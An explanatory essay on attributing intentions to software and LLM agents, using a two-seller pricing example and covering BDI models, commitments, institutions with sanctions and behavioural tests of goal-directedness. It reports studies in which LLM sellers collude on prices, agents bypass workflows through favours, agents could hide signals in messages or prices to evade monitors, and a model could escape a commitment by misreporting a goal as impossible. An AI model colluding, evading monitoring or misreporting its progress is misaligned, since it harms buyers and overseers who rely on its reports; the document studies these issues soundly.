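The records of a BDI agent link an action to an intention, and that intention to a belief and a desire, but they don't show why the agent has that desire. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) adds a further level, called motivation. In the paper's example, greed is a motivation because it doesn't specify any state of affairs to bring about. It may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, and it is then the reason for that goal.

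They represent each motivation by its kind, its strength and whether that strength is fixed or can change. Hunger, for instance, grows while an agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The agent also has a store of possible goals. It estimates how much each set of goals would satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the set that would satisfy them most. It can abandon existing goals by the same method.

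Luck and d'Inverno don't specify how an agent makes this estimate, so suppose that A multiplies the strength of each motivation by how well a goal serves it, then adds the results. A's motivation for profit has a strength of 5, and its motivation for growth has a strength of 2. Holding the price serves profit by 3 and growth by 0, so it scores 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 15. Cutting the price serves profit by 1 and growth by 4, so it scores 5 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 13. A therefore adopts the goal of holding the price. If the strength of its motivation for growth rose to 3, cutting would score 17 and A would cut the price, even though its beliefs and possible goals had not changed.

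This gives the word "motive" a definite meaning, and an investigator can test a claim about A's motive by changing a strength and running A again. But the investigator will also want to know why profit has a strength of 5, and would need to ask the developer who entered the number. Luck and d'Inverno regard an autonomous agent's motivations as innate, but A's innate motivations are whatever the developer entered. A can therefore be autonomous in this sense even if the reasons for its conduct ultimately lie with people.

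Luck and d'Inverno also say that they want simple models for controlling behaviour, not accurate descriptions of real creatures. If an agent with such numbers behaves sensibly, this shows that the numbers work as a control mechanism, but not that other agents, such as those that run on a language model, have anything similar inside them.

### Intentions that agents share

Levesque and colleagues argue that two agents can each intend to do their part, and both know this, without having a joint intention. In their example, two drivers travel in convoy, and the leader is to show the way until the follower knows how to get home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way, he has to give up his goal, but nothing in the arrangement obliges him to stop and tell the follower. The arrangement can also break down while both drivers are still willing and able to continue. The follower may see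 an unexpected turn, wrongly conclude that the leader is lost, and make other plans. Or the follower's car may develop a fault, and he may not dare to pull over in case the leader takes this as a sign that he now knows the way and drives on.

Their definition of a joint commitment relies on mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. To be jointly committed to p, they must mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both of them want it to become true. They must also keep mutually believing that each has p as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it has gone.

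An agent with a weak goal either still wants p, or has privately discovered that p is already true or impossible and wants to make that mutually believed. Each member can therefore allow for the possibility that the other has made such a discovery and is about to report it.

This settles what the members owe each other when the goal fails. Levesque and colleagues prove that an agent that privately discovers the failure drops its commitment to p and commits instead to letting the other know. Once the follower recognises the road, he has to signal to the leader before driving home. Levesque and colleagues suggest that contracts usually have concrete deliverables for the same reason, since each party has to be able to show the other that it has done its part.

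The definition helps distinguish two explanations of the price of 10. Suppose A and B each hold the price only because each expects the other to match a cut. Each then has its own intention, and neither has a duty to warn the other. If A learned that tomorrow was the last day of trading, it could cut to 9 without notice. If they were jointly committed to a price of 10, A would first have to tell B that the arrangement was over. In BDI agents, an investigator could look for this commitment in the stores. If she could see only their messages, the absence of a warning would prove little, because the duty to send one arises only when something has changed.

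Levesque and colleagues make the demanding assumption that agents can always reach the mutual belief they need, and they set aside cases in which communication is impossible. But messages between real agents get lost, and an agent that receives no reply can't tell whether the other received its warning. Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as one way to end a commitment when agents can't agree about the status of the goal.

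Nicholas Jennings developed a related idea, joint responsibility, for industrial software. In electricity transport management, one agent might look for the cause of a fault while another plans how to restore supply. If the first agent learned that there had been no fault, the plan would be pointless, and joint responsibility would require the first agent to tell the second. Jennings also built GRATE, a system with ready-made knowledge about how to cooperate. Designers used it to locate faults in an electricity network and to diagnose problems in a particle accelerator's beam controller, and they got both systems working relatively quickly. This supports the claim that general rules of cooperation can be reused in different industries, but it doesn't measure how much joint responsibility itself improves the agents' performance.

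### Somebody has to write the plans

A BDI agent that drew every logical conclusion from its beliefs could take unlimited time to act. Rao and Georgeff (1995) acknowledge that their ideal loop is impractical for this reason. Their working systems store only simple facts about the present and choose from a library of plans that programmers have written. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) finds that most BDI systems still use ready-made plans rather than computing new ones as they run.

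The plan library also limits what an agent's intentions can explain. An aircraft in OASIS could perhaps arrive on time by flying low at full speed, but its agent has plans only for the most fuel-efficient paths. An investigator who asks why the aircraft didn't fly low won't find the answer in the agent's intentions, because the agent never considered it. She would have to ask the person who wrote the library. Similarly, if A has no plan for cutting its price, its stored intention to charge 10 is real, but charging 10 was its only option.

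Writing plans by hand is feasible when the possible situations are few and familiar, as they are when A chooses between two prices. It is much harder for an agent that negotiates in ordinary language, because the programmer must anticipate what the other party might say. Language models are appealing in large part because they can respond to situations that nobody has described to them in advance.

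### Trained networks have no such slots

A language model has no store of beliefs that an investigator can open. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with older knowledge-based systems, which have one operation for adding a fact and another for asking a question. If a person tells an older system that rain is likely, the system updates a lasting record that it uses in later answers. A language model's knowledge is spread across its weights. A new fact in the prompt affects only the current session, and changing what the model has learned means retraining at least part of it, which is costly.

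If A runs on such a model, its owner can't search the weights for the belief that B matches price cuts and delete it. The owner can write "B does not match price cuts" in the prompt, but A may still be influenced by what the model learned in training about how sellers behave. The prompt is easy to read, but it doesn't list everything A believes.

Singh's account offers a way to attribute intentions to such systems. He treats intentions as abstractions from an agent's strategy, and he wants the theory to apply to agents that don't store explicit plans. An investigator could then say that an LLM agent intends to hold its price, on the grounds that its strategy leads to that outcome. But she would have to infer the strategy from the agent's choices or the model's internal activity, so she would lose the main advantage of the BDI design, which is that intentions can be read directly from the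 agent's stored states.

### Language models inside a BDI agent

Designers can combine the two approaches. Agiollo and Omicini survey systems that combine machine learning with BDI agents, and classify them by whether the learned part deals with beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They cite a proposal by Ricci and colleagues to use generative AI at key steps of the BDI cycle. They also agree with Ricci and colleagues that much current work on agents treats concepts such as belief and intention as unnecessary, a tendency they call "eliminativism". They think this damages the engineering of intelligent systems, though it may do no harm in simple systems with few agents.

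Many LLM agents already keep a written description of their surroundings, and Agiollo and Omicini suggest that this text can be seen as the agent's store of beliefs. The comparison is a useful starting point, but it may overstate the similarity. A's BDI version uses the stored belief that B matches cuts to calculate a price of 10. A sentence in a text file has the same role only if the model uses it when it acts.

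How much an investigator can explain from the records depends on which steps a language model performs. If the model only turns B's messages into beliefs, while ordinary code compares the options and sets the price, she can still explain the price from the stored intention, but she has to check whether the model interpreted the messages correctly. If the model also proposes the options, she can still find out which one A chose and why it scored best, but not why the model failed to propose another. If the model does everything, including writing its intention to a file and reading that file each morning before choosing the price, the intention is just more text in its prompt.

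### Whether a stated intention governs what the agent does

When an LLM agent writes "I will hold the price at 10 until day 30", the sentence may be a commitment that guides its later choices, or just plausible text with little effect on them. An investigator can find out which by changing the sentence. She restores the agent to its state on the morning of day 12, replaces the sentence with "I will cut the price to 9", changes nothing else, and runs the agent many times with each version.

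Suppose A charges a price of 10 in 80 of 100 runs with the original sentence and in 78 of 100 with the new one. The stated intention then has almost no effect, however well it fits the price. If the figures are 96 and 5, the sentence largely determines what A does. But A might still be following it as an instruction for one morning, so the investigator also has to test whether the intention persists. She could tell A that B will be slow to react this week and see whether A keeps its earlier decision. With a BDI agent, she would know from its commitment strategy what kind of news should make it reconsider. An LLM agent with only a note has no such rule unless someone has written one, and it may reconsider on one run and not on the next.

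An explanation that A gives after the event is weaker evidence of A's intention. If the owner asks on day 13 why A charged 10 on day 12, the model composes an answer from the available records, as another model could. The answer may be correct, but the intention it describes may not have existed when A set the price, whereas the BDI version had stored its intention on day 1.

A designer can make the stated intention binding by taking the daily choice away from the model. The model proposes an intention, and ordinary code stores it and posts the price it requires. The code accepts a new intention only when the old one has succeeded, become impossible or lost its purpose. Someone still has to judge whether any of these conditions holds, and if the model does so, it can release itself from a commitment by reporting that the goal has become impossible. With a reliable check on such reports, the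 stored intention does explain why A charged 10 on day 12, but not why the model proposed that intention on day 1.

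## The view that intentions belong to roles, norms and public commitments

A's owner can look up an intention that A has stored, change it and run A again. Buyers, B's owner and the company that runs the marketplace see only A's prices, messages and deliveries, and they have to work out from these what to expect of A.

This is normal when agents belong to different people, and the computer scientist Singh bases an argument on it in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. Earlier languages for agents defined a message's meaning by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. Under that definition, A's offer is genuine only if A intends to sell. But independent developers build their agents in different ways, so there is no uniform way to find out what each one believes or intends, and a buyer could never check whether A's offer was genuine.

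Singh instead gives messages a public meaning. An offer commits A to sell, whatever A had in mind when it sent the offer, and anyone who sees the offer and the later delivery can tell whether A kept its word. More generally, holders of this view explain an agent's conduct by its promises, its role and the rules it has accepted. They can accept that A also has private goals, but they argue that other agents can't rely on goals they can't inspect.

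### From promise to refund

Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, distinguishes a public commitment from the kind Bratman had in mind, an agent's commitment to its own plans. A public commitment has four parts. The debtor is the agent that owes something to another agent, the creditor. The condition is what has to happen before the debt falls due, and the content is what the debtor must then bring about. The usual notation is C(debtor, creditor, condition, content).

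Suppose A's listing includes a price promise. If B was cheaper on the day of purchase, A will refund the difference within three days of a claim, and buyers have a week to claim. When a buyer pays A 10 on day 12, the sale creates this commitment:

C(A, buyer, B charged less on day 12 and the buyer claims by day 19, A refunds the difference within three days of the claim)

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* names the states a commitment can pass through. In the example, they are as follows.

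| What happens | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The buyer pays A 10 on day 12 | Conditional: A owes a refund only if the condition comes true |
| The buyer claims on day 13 and shows that B charged 9 on day 12 | Detached: the condition has come true, and A owes 1 |
| A pays 1 by day 16 | Satisfied |
| Day 16 ends and A has not paid | Violated |
| Day 19 ends and the buyer has made no claim | Expired |

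The parties can also alter a commitment in several ways, which Singh (1999) lists in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*. The buyer can release A from the refund, or assign the refund to a friend she gave the item to. A payment company can take over A's debt, which Singh calls delegation. A can cancel the promise, but only as far as the marketplace's rules allow. The marketplace is the group that forms the context of the commitment, and it settles disputes between debtor and creditor.

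A has complied if it owes nothing under a detached commitment when trading ends. An investigator can establish this from the prices, claims and payments, without A's prompt or weights, but she needs to know the local conventions. Singh points out that a stockbroker's price quote usually just reports the last trade, whereas a merchant's quote is an offer. That offer may stand for 30 days between businesses, or for a minute when an airline sells a ticket.

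An agent can be committed to doing something without having it as a goal. In one of Singh's examples, an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some not to turn up, and it compensates people if too many do. Similarly, A can be committed to paying refunds while its only goal is profit and it hopes nobody claims.

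Singh also denies that a commitment, unlike the joint intentions of BDI agents, needs mutual belief. If Bianca offers Alessia a camera and Alessia privately doubts that Bianca will send it, the offer still binds Bianca, and Alessia can still complain. Mutual belief would be too fragile a basis for commitments, because a doubt even at the hundredth level of "she believes that I believe" would break it.

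An agent can also be committed to a claim. If A tells a buyer that its price is 10 because its costs have risen, the buyer can ask for proof of the increase, whether or not anything in the model amounts to a belief about costs. It is useful to treat the fluent reasons that language models give as commitments of this kind. Proof would show that A's costs had risen, but not that this was why A charged 10.

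The approach also gives a fairly definite test for an agreement between A and B, which is whether they exchanged messages that, by the conventions in force, committed each to charge 10 as long as the other did. If they didn't, neither owes the other anything, even if each expects the other to match a price cut. The test becomes less definite if it includes the implicit commitments that Singh also recognises, such as not pushing in at a bus stop. Someone could say that months of equal prices amount to an implicit commitment, but they would be inferring it from behaviour, without a recorded promise as evidence.

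### What a role adds to its holder

Some holders of the view also describe how social position changes an agent's own beliefs and goals. *Social Mental Shaping* (Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman, 2001) extends the BDI model to do this. It treats a role as a set of beliefs, goals and other attitudes that an agent may adopt when it takes on the role. For example, an agent that becomes a secretary may adopt the goal of fulfilling the boss's goals whenever required, even if there is no boss yet.

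They also describe two other routes. An agent may change its attitudes because of a relationship with a particular agent, such as the boss who eventually arrives, or it may adopt another agent's belief or goal without any relationship between them. All three could influence A. The role of seller might give it the goal of answering questions within a day, a regular buyer might lead it to keep extra stock, and a stranger's post might convince it that price cuts never pay.

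Two agents in the same role can behave differently, because the role is only part of what drives them. If every seller on the marketplace charges the highest permitted price, the role or the rules may explain it. If only A and B do, the investigator has to look for something else those two share.

Panzarasa and colleagues describe how social influence works but leave aside when and why an agent gives in to it. Their account also puts the effects of a role back inside the agent, where an outsider can't see them. For an LLM agent, the role is often a paragraph in the prompt, and only the owner can remove that paragraph to test its effect.

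### What a group intends

A group can pursue something that none of its members pursues. A crew that builds the walls of a house may leave for its next job without caring about the roof, yet the whole team intends to put the roof on after the walls. The example comes from Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, who wants a theory that also covers ant colonies, whose members may not know that they belong to a group. His basic definition is:

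G intends p if and only if G has some strategy Y, and Y leads to p.

A group has a strategy if each member has its part of it. The strategy leads to p if p comes about in every possible course of events in which the members perform their parts, subject to the group's structure. The structure is the set of restrictions on how members interact, such as a rule in a group of four that three members obey the fourth.

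Singh applies the definition to a pursuit game on a grid. Four blue agents win if they occupy the four squares next to a red agent, and they lose if the red agent reaches the edge. One blue agent's strategy is to get above the red agent, and the others' strategies are to get to its right, below it and to its left. Together these strategies produce a win, so the group intends to win although no member intends anything beyond reaching its own square.

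Suppose each of the two sellers has the strategy of charging 10 as long as the other does, and 9 otherwise. If both start at 10 and carry out their strategies, the buyers will still be paying 10 on day 30, so under the definition the pair intends this. The pair also intends the buyers to pay 100 more a day than they would at 9, because that follows necessarily.

Singh accepts that consequences shouldn't always count as intended. His stricter definition also requires that the strategy be meant to produce the result. One version requires at least one member to mean its own part to produce that result, another requires all members to, and a third requires them to mutually believe that they all do. Under this definition, the sellers would not intend the buyers' loss if neither meant its strategy to cause it. But to apply it, an investigator has to know what the members mean their strategies to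 achieve, which is the sort of private fact that the public approach was supposed to avoid relying on.

### Methods for designing a society of agents

Software designers have several methods for describing systems in social terms before anybody builds the agents.

Eric Yu developed i* in the 1990s. The designer lists the actors, both people and machines, and draws what each depends on the others for: a goal, a task, a resource, or a quality such as fairness that has no sharp test. A second diagram shows each actor's reasons. In the marketplace, A's owner depends on A for profit, A depends on the operator for a fair place in the search results, and the operator depends on sellers for fees. Tropos extends the same diagrams through the later stages of design, down to the plans of individual agents, so that an investigator can trace a plan back to the person whose goal it serves.

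In Gaia, the designer starts from roles and specifies each one's responsibilities, its permissions, the work it does alone and the protocols by which it deals with other roles. Responsibilities include things that must eventually happen, such as answering every claim, and conditions that must always hold, such as a price no lower than cost. The original version assumed that the agents did not truly conflict, and a later version added rules for organisations whose members have their own interests.

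Electronic institutions are meant for open systems, in which the designer doesn't build the agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how these institutions specify roles, scenes, permitted messages and the moves from one scene to the next, separately from the agents' internal workings. In a refund scene, for instance, a buyer may submit a claim, the seller may pay or object, and only the operator may rule on an objection.

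| Method | What the designer writes down | What the designer must know or control |
|---|---|---|
| **i\*** | Actors, their goals and their dependencies | The parties and their interests |
| **Tropos** | The same, followed through to agents' plans | The parties' interests and the construction of the agents |
| **Gaia** | Roles, responsibilities, permissions and protocols | The organisation and the work to be done in it |
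| **Electronic institution** | Roles, scenes, permitted moves and sanctions | The platform, and evidence of violations |

An institution can enforce a rule by making violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or by detecting violations and imposing sanctions. The checker that Lo and colleagues place between a model and its tools is an example of regimentation. The marketplace could likewise take refunds directly from A's account. Singh thinks designers who force every module to behave correctly don't need commitments, because commitments are for agents that are free to break them. Bădică and colleagues explain that where violations are possible, the designer can either appoint a "guardian" agent that watches the others and can fine or exclude them, or let the agents enforce the rules themselves.

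Each of these methods simplifies the social ideas it borrows. Jones, Artikis and Pitt object in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* that computer scientists often choose a representation because a program can process it easily, without a clear picture of what they have left out. One of their examples is the standard for role-based access control, which reduces a role mainly to a set of permissions, although its own descriptions also mention qualifications and responsibilities. If the marketplace defined a seller only by what it may do, the definition would contain no duty to buyers that A could be accused of neglecting.

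### The case for using these ideas with language models

Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that developers of LLM agents are neglecting decades of such work. They say most current systems treat agency as a property of one agent at a time and let agents coordinate in ordinary language, with no guaranteed meaning. They imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor to the university and has his agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. He wants the host's agent to look up the answer, but it might instead ask the visitor and give his request as the reason. Older agent languages had separate message types for these two requests.

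Dignum and Dignum don't want norms to be only constraints. People learn how a norm works mainly when someone breaks it. For example, everybody accepts that a man may speed to get his partner to hospital before she gives birth. Such violations are rare and varied, so Dignum and Dignum doubt that a language model can learn from text when a violation is acceptable. They suggest building a traditional agent first and using a language model for particular parts. The agent would check that the model produced the expected result.

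They argue from principle and offer no experiment in support. Their doubt about what models can learn is also open to challenge, since people write a great deal about excuses and exceptions. The point about messages is stronger, because a developer can give two requests different meanings without settling what the model understands.

Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) sketch such a design in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*. When a coding agent submits a change, a testing agent becomes committed to providing test results. Violating that commitment automatically creates a new one, for example to pass the job to a human reviewer. A language model translates everyday promises into the same form, so "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours" becomes a commitment with a deadline. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual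 agents, but the norms for teams and the evaluation are still plans.

### Experiments with rules and sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether rules change what LLM sellers do. Two firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and total supply determined prices. Firms can collude in such a market by each specialising in different products. The researchers compared three conditions, running each 90 times across six combinations of models. The first had no rules against collusion. The second included a written prohibition in the prompt. In the third, one program looked for evidence of collusion in the public results, and another applied penalties from a published list and logged them.

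The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. The average collusion score was 3.1 without rules and 1.8 with monitoring and penalties, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% (45 runs) to 5.6% (5 runs). The institution never rewrote a firm's decisions, so the firms themselves must have chosen differently.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions in a prompt do not bind agents that have a strong incentive to ignore them. The result supports using sanctions, but it does not show what the firms were trying to do. Both the monitor and the researchers' scale relied on patterns in the market, so a firm that had given up colluding and one that had learned to avoid those patterns could have received the same score.

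Sanctions can also fail when agents have to apply them to one another. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven LLM agents play a 15-round game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute any number of them to a shared fund. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the contributor's group, so an agent did best by giving nothing while the others gave everything. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay 1 token to either give another member 1 or take 3 away.

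| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

People in the earlier experiment on which the game was based contributed 18.3 on average and punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished. The o3-mini agents always joined the group with sanctions and still contributed only about half their tokens, so a sanctioning institution was not enough to secure cooperation. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the figures are weak evidence of what newer ones would do. The underlying difficulty doesn't depend on the model, though, because punishing others leaves an agent worse off, and each member gains if another member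 does it instead.

The content of a norm also matters. *The Helpful Agent Problem (2026)* studies LLM agents that bypass their organisation's intended workflow by doing one another favours. Norms that limited what a helper could do worked better than norms about where to send requests. Removing the agents' shared channel cut the rate of favours from 86% to 20%, and agents stopped volunteering them. Much of the agents' helpfulness therefore depended on the channel, which an investigator who looked only at their instructions would have missed.

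*Artificial Institutions (2026)* likewise found that rules on matters such as communication and order of play could change the collective result while the agents' preferences, payoff instructions and identities stayed the same. It is therefore risky to infer a group's wishes from its behavior. None of these comparisons shows that rules are a better remedy than more capable agents. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence? (2026)* proposes to test this by pairing each institutional change with a matched increase in capability, and by disabling the mechanism thought to produce the institutional change's effect.

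### A promise kept for an unknown reason

A's price promise shows how little a kept commitment may reveal. Without the promise, B could earn 300 in a day by undercutting A at a price of 9. With the promise, if B cuts its price to 9, a buyer who claims A's refund pays 9 at either seller. If all the buyers know this, half of them still buy from A, and B earns 50 × 3 = 150. That is less than the 200 it earns at 10, so the promise removes B's reason to cut its price.

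A may have made the promise to reassure buyers, or to keep B's price at 10. In either case, the promise would have the same four parts and A would pay the same refunds. An investigator who checked only whether A kept the promise would find that A had a perfect record, while the buyers went on paying 10.

The view also depends on detecting when agents break norms or commitments. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe monitoring norms as a persistent bottleneck in open systems, where no one sees everything. Agents can hide signals in innocent-looking messages or in their prices. Even a clear commitment is of little use to a buyer who can't prove what B charged on day 12.

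Singh thinks people who ask how anyone can guarantee that agents will keep their commitments are assuming that agents would behave perfectly if nobody wrote the commitments down. Writing them down doesn't cause violations, and it gives everyone a clear statement of what compliance is. It also lets designers create protocols in which the parties can check compliance. On motives, holders of the view can add that a buyer who is owed 1 needs the money, whatever A's reason for withholding it. The operator could ban price promises because of their effect on competition, without having to show why any particular seller made one.

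This is a good answer for most everyday disputes. It works less well when the same conduct may or may not be innocent. If the unit cost rose from 6 to 9.50, both sellers would have to charge 10 to make any profit, and an operator that penalised matching high prices would punish them for doing so. To treat them fairly, the operator would have to find out why the prices matched.

Motives also matter for predicting what A will do elsewhere. One version of A might pay refunds because its owner told it to deal honestly, and another because the marketplace fines sellers that don't pay. The marketplace can treat the two versions alike as long as it checks every claim. But if the owner moved A to a market where nobody checked, the first version would keep paying and the second would probably stop.

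## The view that intentions can be inferred from one agent's choices and internal states

Holders of the fourth view study an agent's motives mainly through experiments, such as moving A to a market where nobody checked refunds. They treat a claim about an agent's goal as a prediction of what it would do in other circumstances, which they test by changing the circumstances. If they have access to the model, they also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, for signs of what it expects and plans. This view doesn't require the agent to store its intentions in a readable form or promise anyone anything.

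The view develops Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett did not provide a way to calculate how much it helps to attribute a particular goal to a system, and later researchers have tried to supply one.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An agent scores highly for a goal if the hypothesis that it pursues this goal predicts its choices much better than chance.

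The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. A goal alone doesn't predict a single behaviour, because agents can pursue the same goal with more or less skill. MacDermott and colleagues therefore imagine a set of model agents. For each average utility that an agent could achieve in the situation, the set contains the agent that achieves exactly that average and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The real agent's score depends on the model agent that predicts it best:

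MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[log m(D | S) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the real agent's policy, meaning its probability of choosing each action in each situation, and m is a model agent's policy. D is the chosen action, S is what the agent observes, n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the real agent's behaviour. If the agent makes several decisions, the total is the sum of their terms.

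For a single decision, a model agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility). If β is 0, it chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more often.

Suppose an agent has two actions and picks the better one 90% of the time. The model agent that best predicts it also picks that action 90% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the average log-probability that the model agent gives to the agent's choices is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47, compared with log₂ ½ = −1 for a coin toss. The agent therefore scores −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits. An agent that picks the better action half the time scores 0, and one that always picks it scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the mouse in their example, which moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits.

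An agent that always picks the worse action also scores 1 bit, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such an agent a negative score instead. Multiplying every utility by 2 doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small simulated world in which an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they made a good agent act randomly more often, its score fell towards 0. When they made the target area larger, even agents that played perfectly scored lower for the goal of reaching it. More ways of behaving would now have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach the target.

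The measure can distinguish a profit-seeking seller from one that repeats its price. Suppose two kinds of day are equally common. On one, B will match a price cut, so A earns more by charging 10. On the other, B is slow to react, so A earns more by charging 9, by the same margin. A seller that always chooses the more profitable price scores 1 bit a day for profit, while a seller that always charges 10 makes the more profitable choice only half the time and scores 0. But if the investigator has records only of days when B would match a cut, the seller that always charges 10 also scores 1 bit a day for profit. It scores just as highly for maximising A and B's combined profit, and for displaying the number 10.

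MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any agent that behaves predictably can look fully directed at its own actions, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. An agent can also score misleadingly low if it pursues something nobody thought to measure.

The measure also helps only to a limited extent in separating means from ends. Suppose A's price affects its owner's wealth only through the day's takings. MacDermott and colleagues prove that A must then score at least as highly for the takings as for the wealth. A high score for takings therefore would not show whether A's motive is the takings themselves or the owner's benefit.

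### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define what it means for an agent to intend a particular outcome. By their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

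In simplified notation, an agent that chose action a intended outcome o if there is an alternative a′ such that

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with o guaranteed)

where EU is the agent's expected utility. Suppose A wants profit for its owner and B would match any cut. Over a 30-day month, A earns 6,000 by holding its price at 10 and 4,650 by cutting to 9. Now suppose B's price would stay at 10 whatever A did. By cutting, A would earn 300 a day instead of 200, or 9,000 over the month. Since 6,000 is less than 9,000, A held its price in order to keep B's price at 10.

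However, a profit-seeking A expected the buyers to pay more without intending it. Together they pay 100 a day more when both sellers charge 10 than when both charge 9. Suppose the marketplace would charge the buyers an access fee of 100 a day if A cut its price, cancelling their savings. A would still earn only 4,650 by cutting, so it would still keep its price at 10. By Rao and Georgeff's logic, a BDI agent in A's position would also expect the buyers' loss without intending it.

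An investigator can use such guarantees as experiments. Three explanations of A's pricing all predict a price of 10 on an ordinary day. Their predictions differ if she fixes B's price at 10, or if she also arranges for a price of 9 to attract 200 buyers instead of 100.

| What drives A | Ordinary day | B's price fixed at 10 | B's price fixed at 10, and 200 buyers come at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit for its owner** | 10 | 9, because 300 is more than 200 | 9, because 600 is more than 200 |
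| **The sellers' combined profit** | 10 | 10, because 400 is more than 300 | 9, because 600 is more than 400 |
| **Repeating yesterday's price** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ward and colleagues refine the definition for agents with several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, with no single reason being enough. She intends to get the tax deduction, but she would still donate if only the deduction were guaranteed either way. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative, keeping the money, just as good. They count every outcome in that set as intended. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in the set, so it doesn't count as intended.

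An outsider usually can't calculate an agent's expected utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions give the same result for an agent that always adapts optimally and switches only when it gains by doing so. Real agents may not meet these conditions. If A failed to notice that B's price was fixed, it would stay at 10, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that A had not been trying to keep B's price up.

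Researchers applied the behavioural test to an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many positions, changed course to collect them. On the original levels, both agents would have seemed to be running to get the coin.

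Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. In one conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user said that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention. In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. These were individual demonstrations, and a firmer result would need many repetitions of each conversation.

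The test can mislead. In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, or the mention of the explosive may have led it to prioritize avoiding harm over being helpful. On either interpretation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

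### Willingness and ability

An agent can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, so failure is hard to interpret. Suppose B never reacts to A's price, so A would earn 300 a day by charging 9 but only 200 by charging 10. A charges 9 on 60% of days and averages 260, barely more than the 250 it would average by choosing at random. A's owner wonders whether it is trying to earn a profit.

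Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

If separate tests show that A can always predict B's response, A could earn 300 a day, and its score is (260 − 250) / (300 − 250) = 0.2. If the tests show that A predicts correctly only 60% of the time, the most it could earn is 260 a day, and its score is 1. The same prices would suggest that A is half-hearted in the first case, and fully committed but less able in the second.

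Everitt and colleagues gave models tasks with simulated building blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure their heights only imprecisely, but repeated measurements would improve its estimates. The researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block on its own and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They could then compare the model's actual tower with the simulated builder's. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build them despite interruptions, or to do all of this with unknown block heights.

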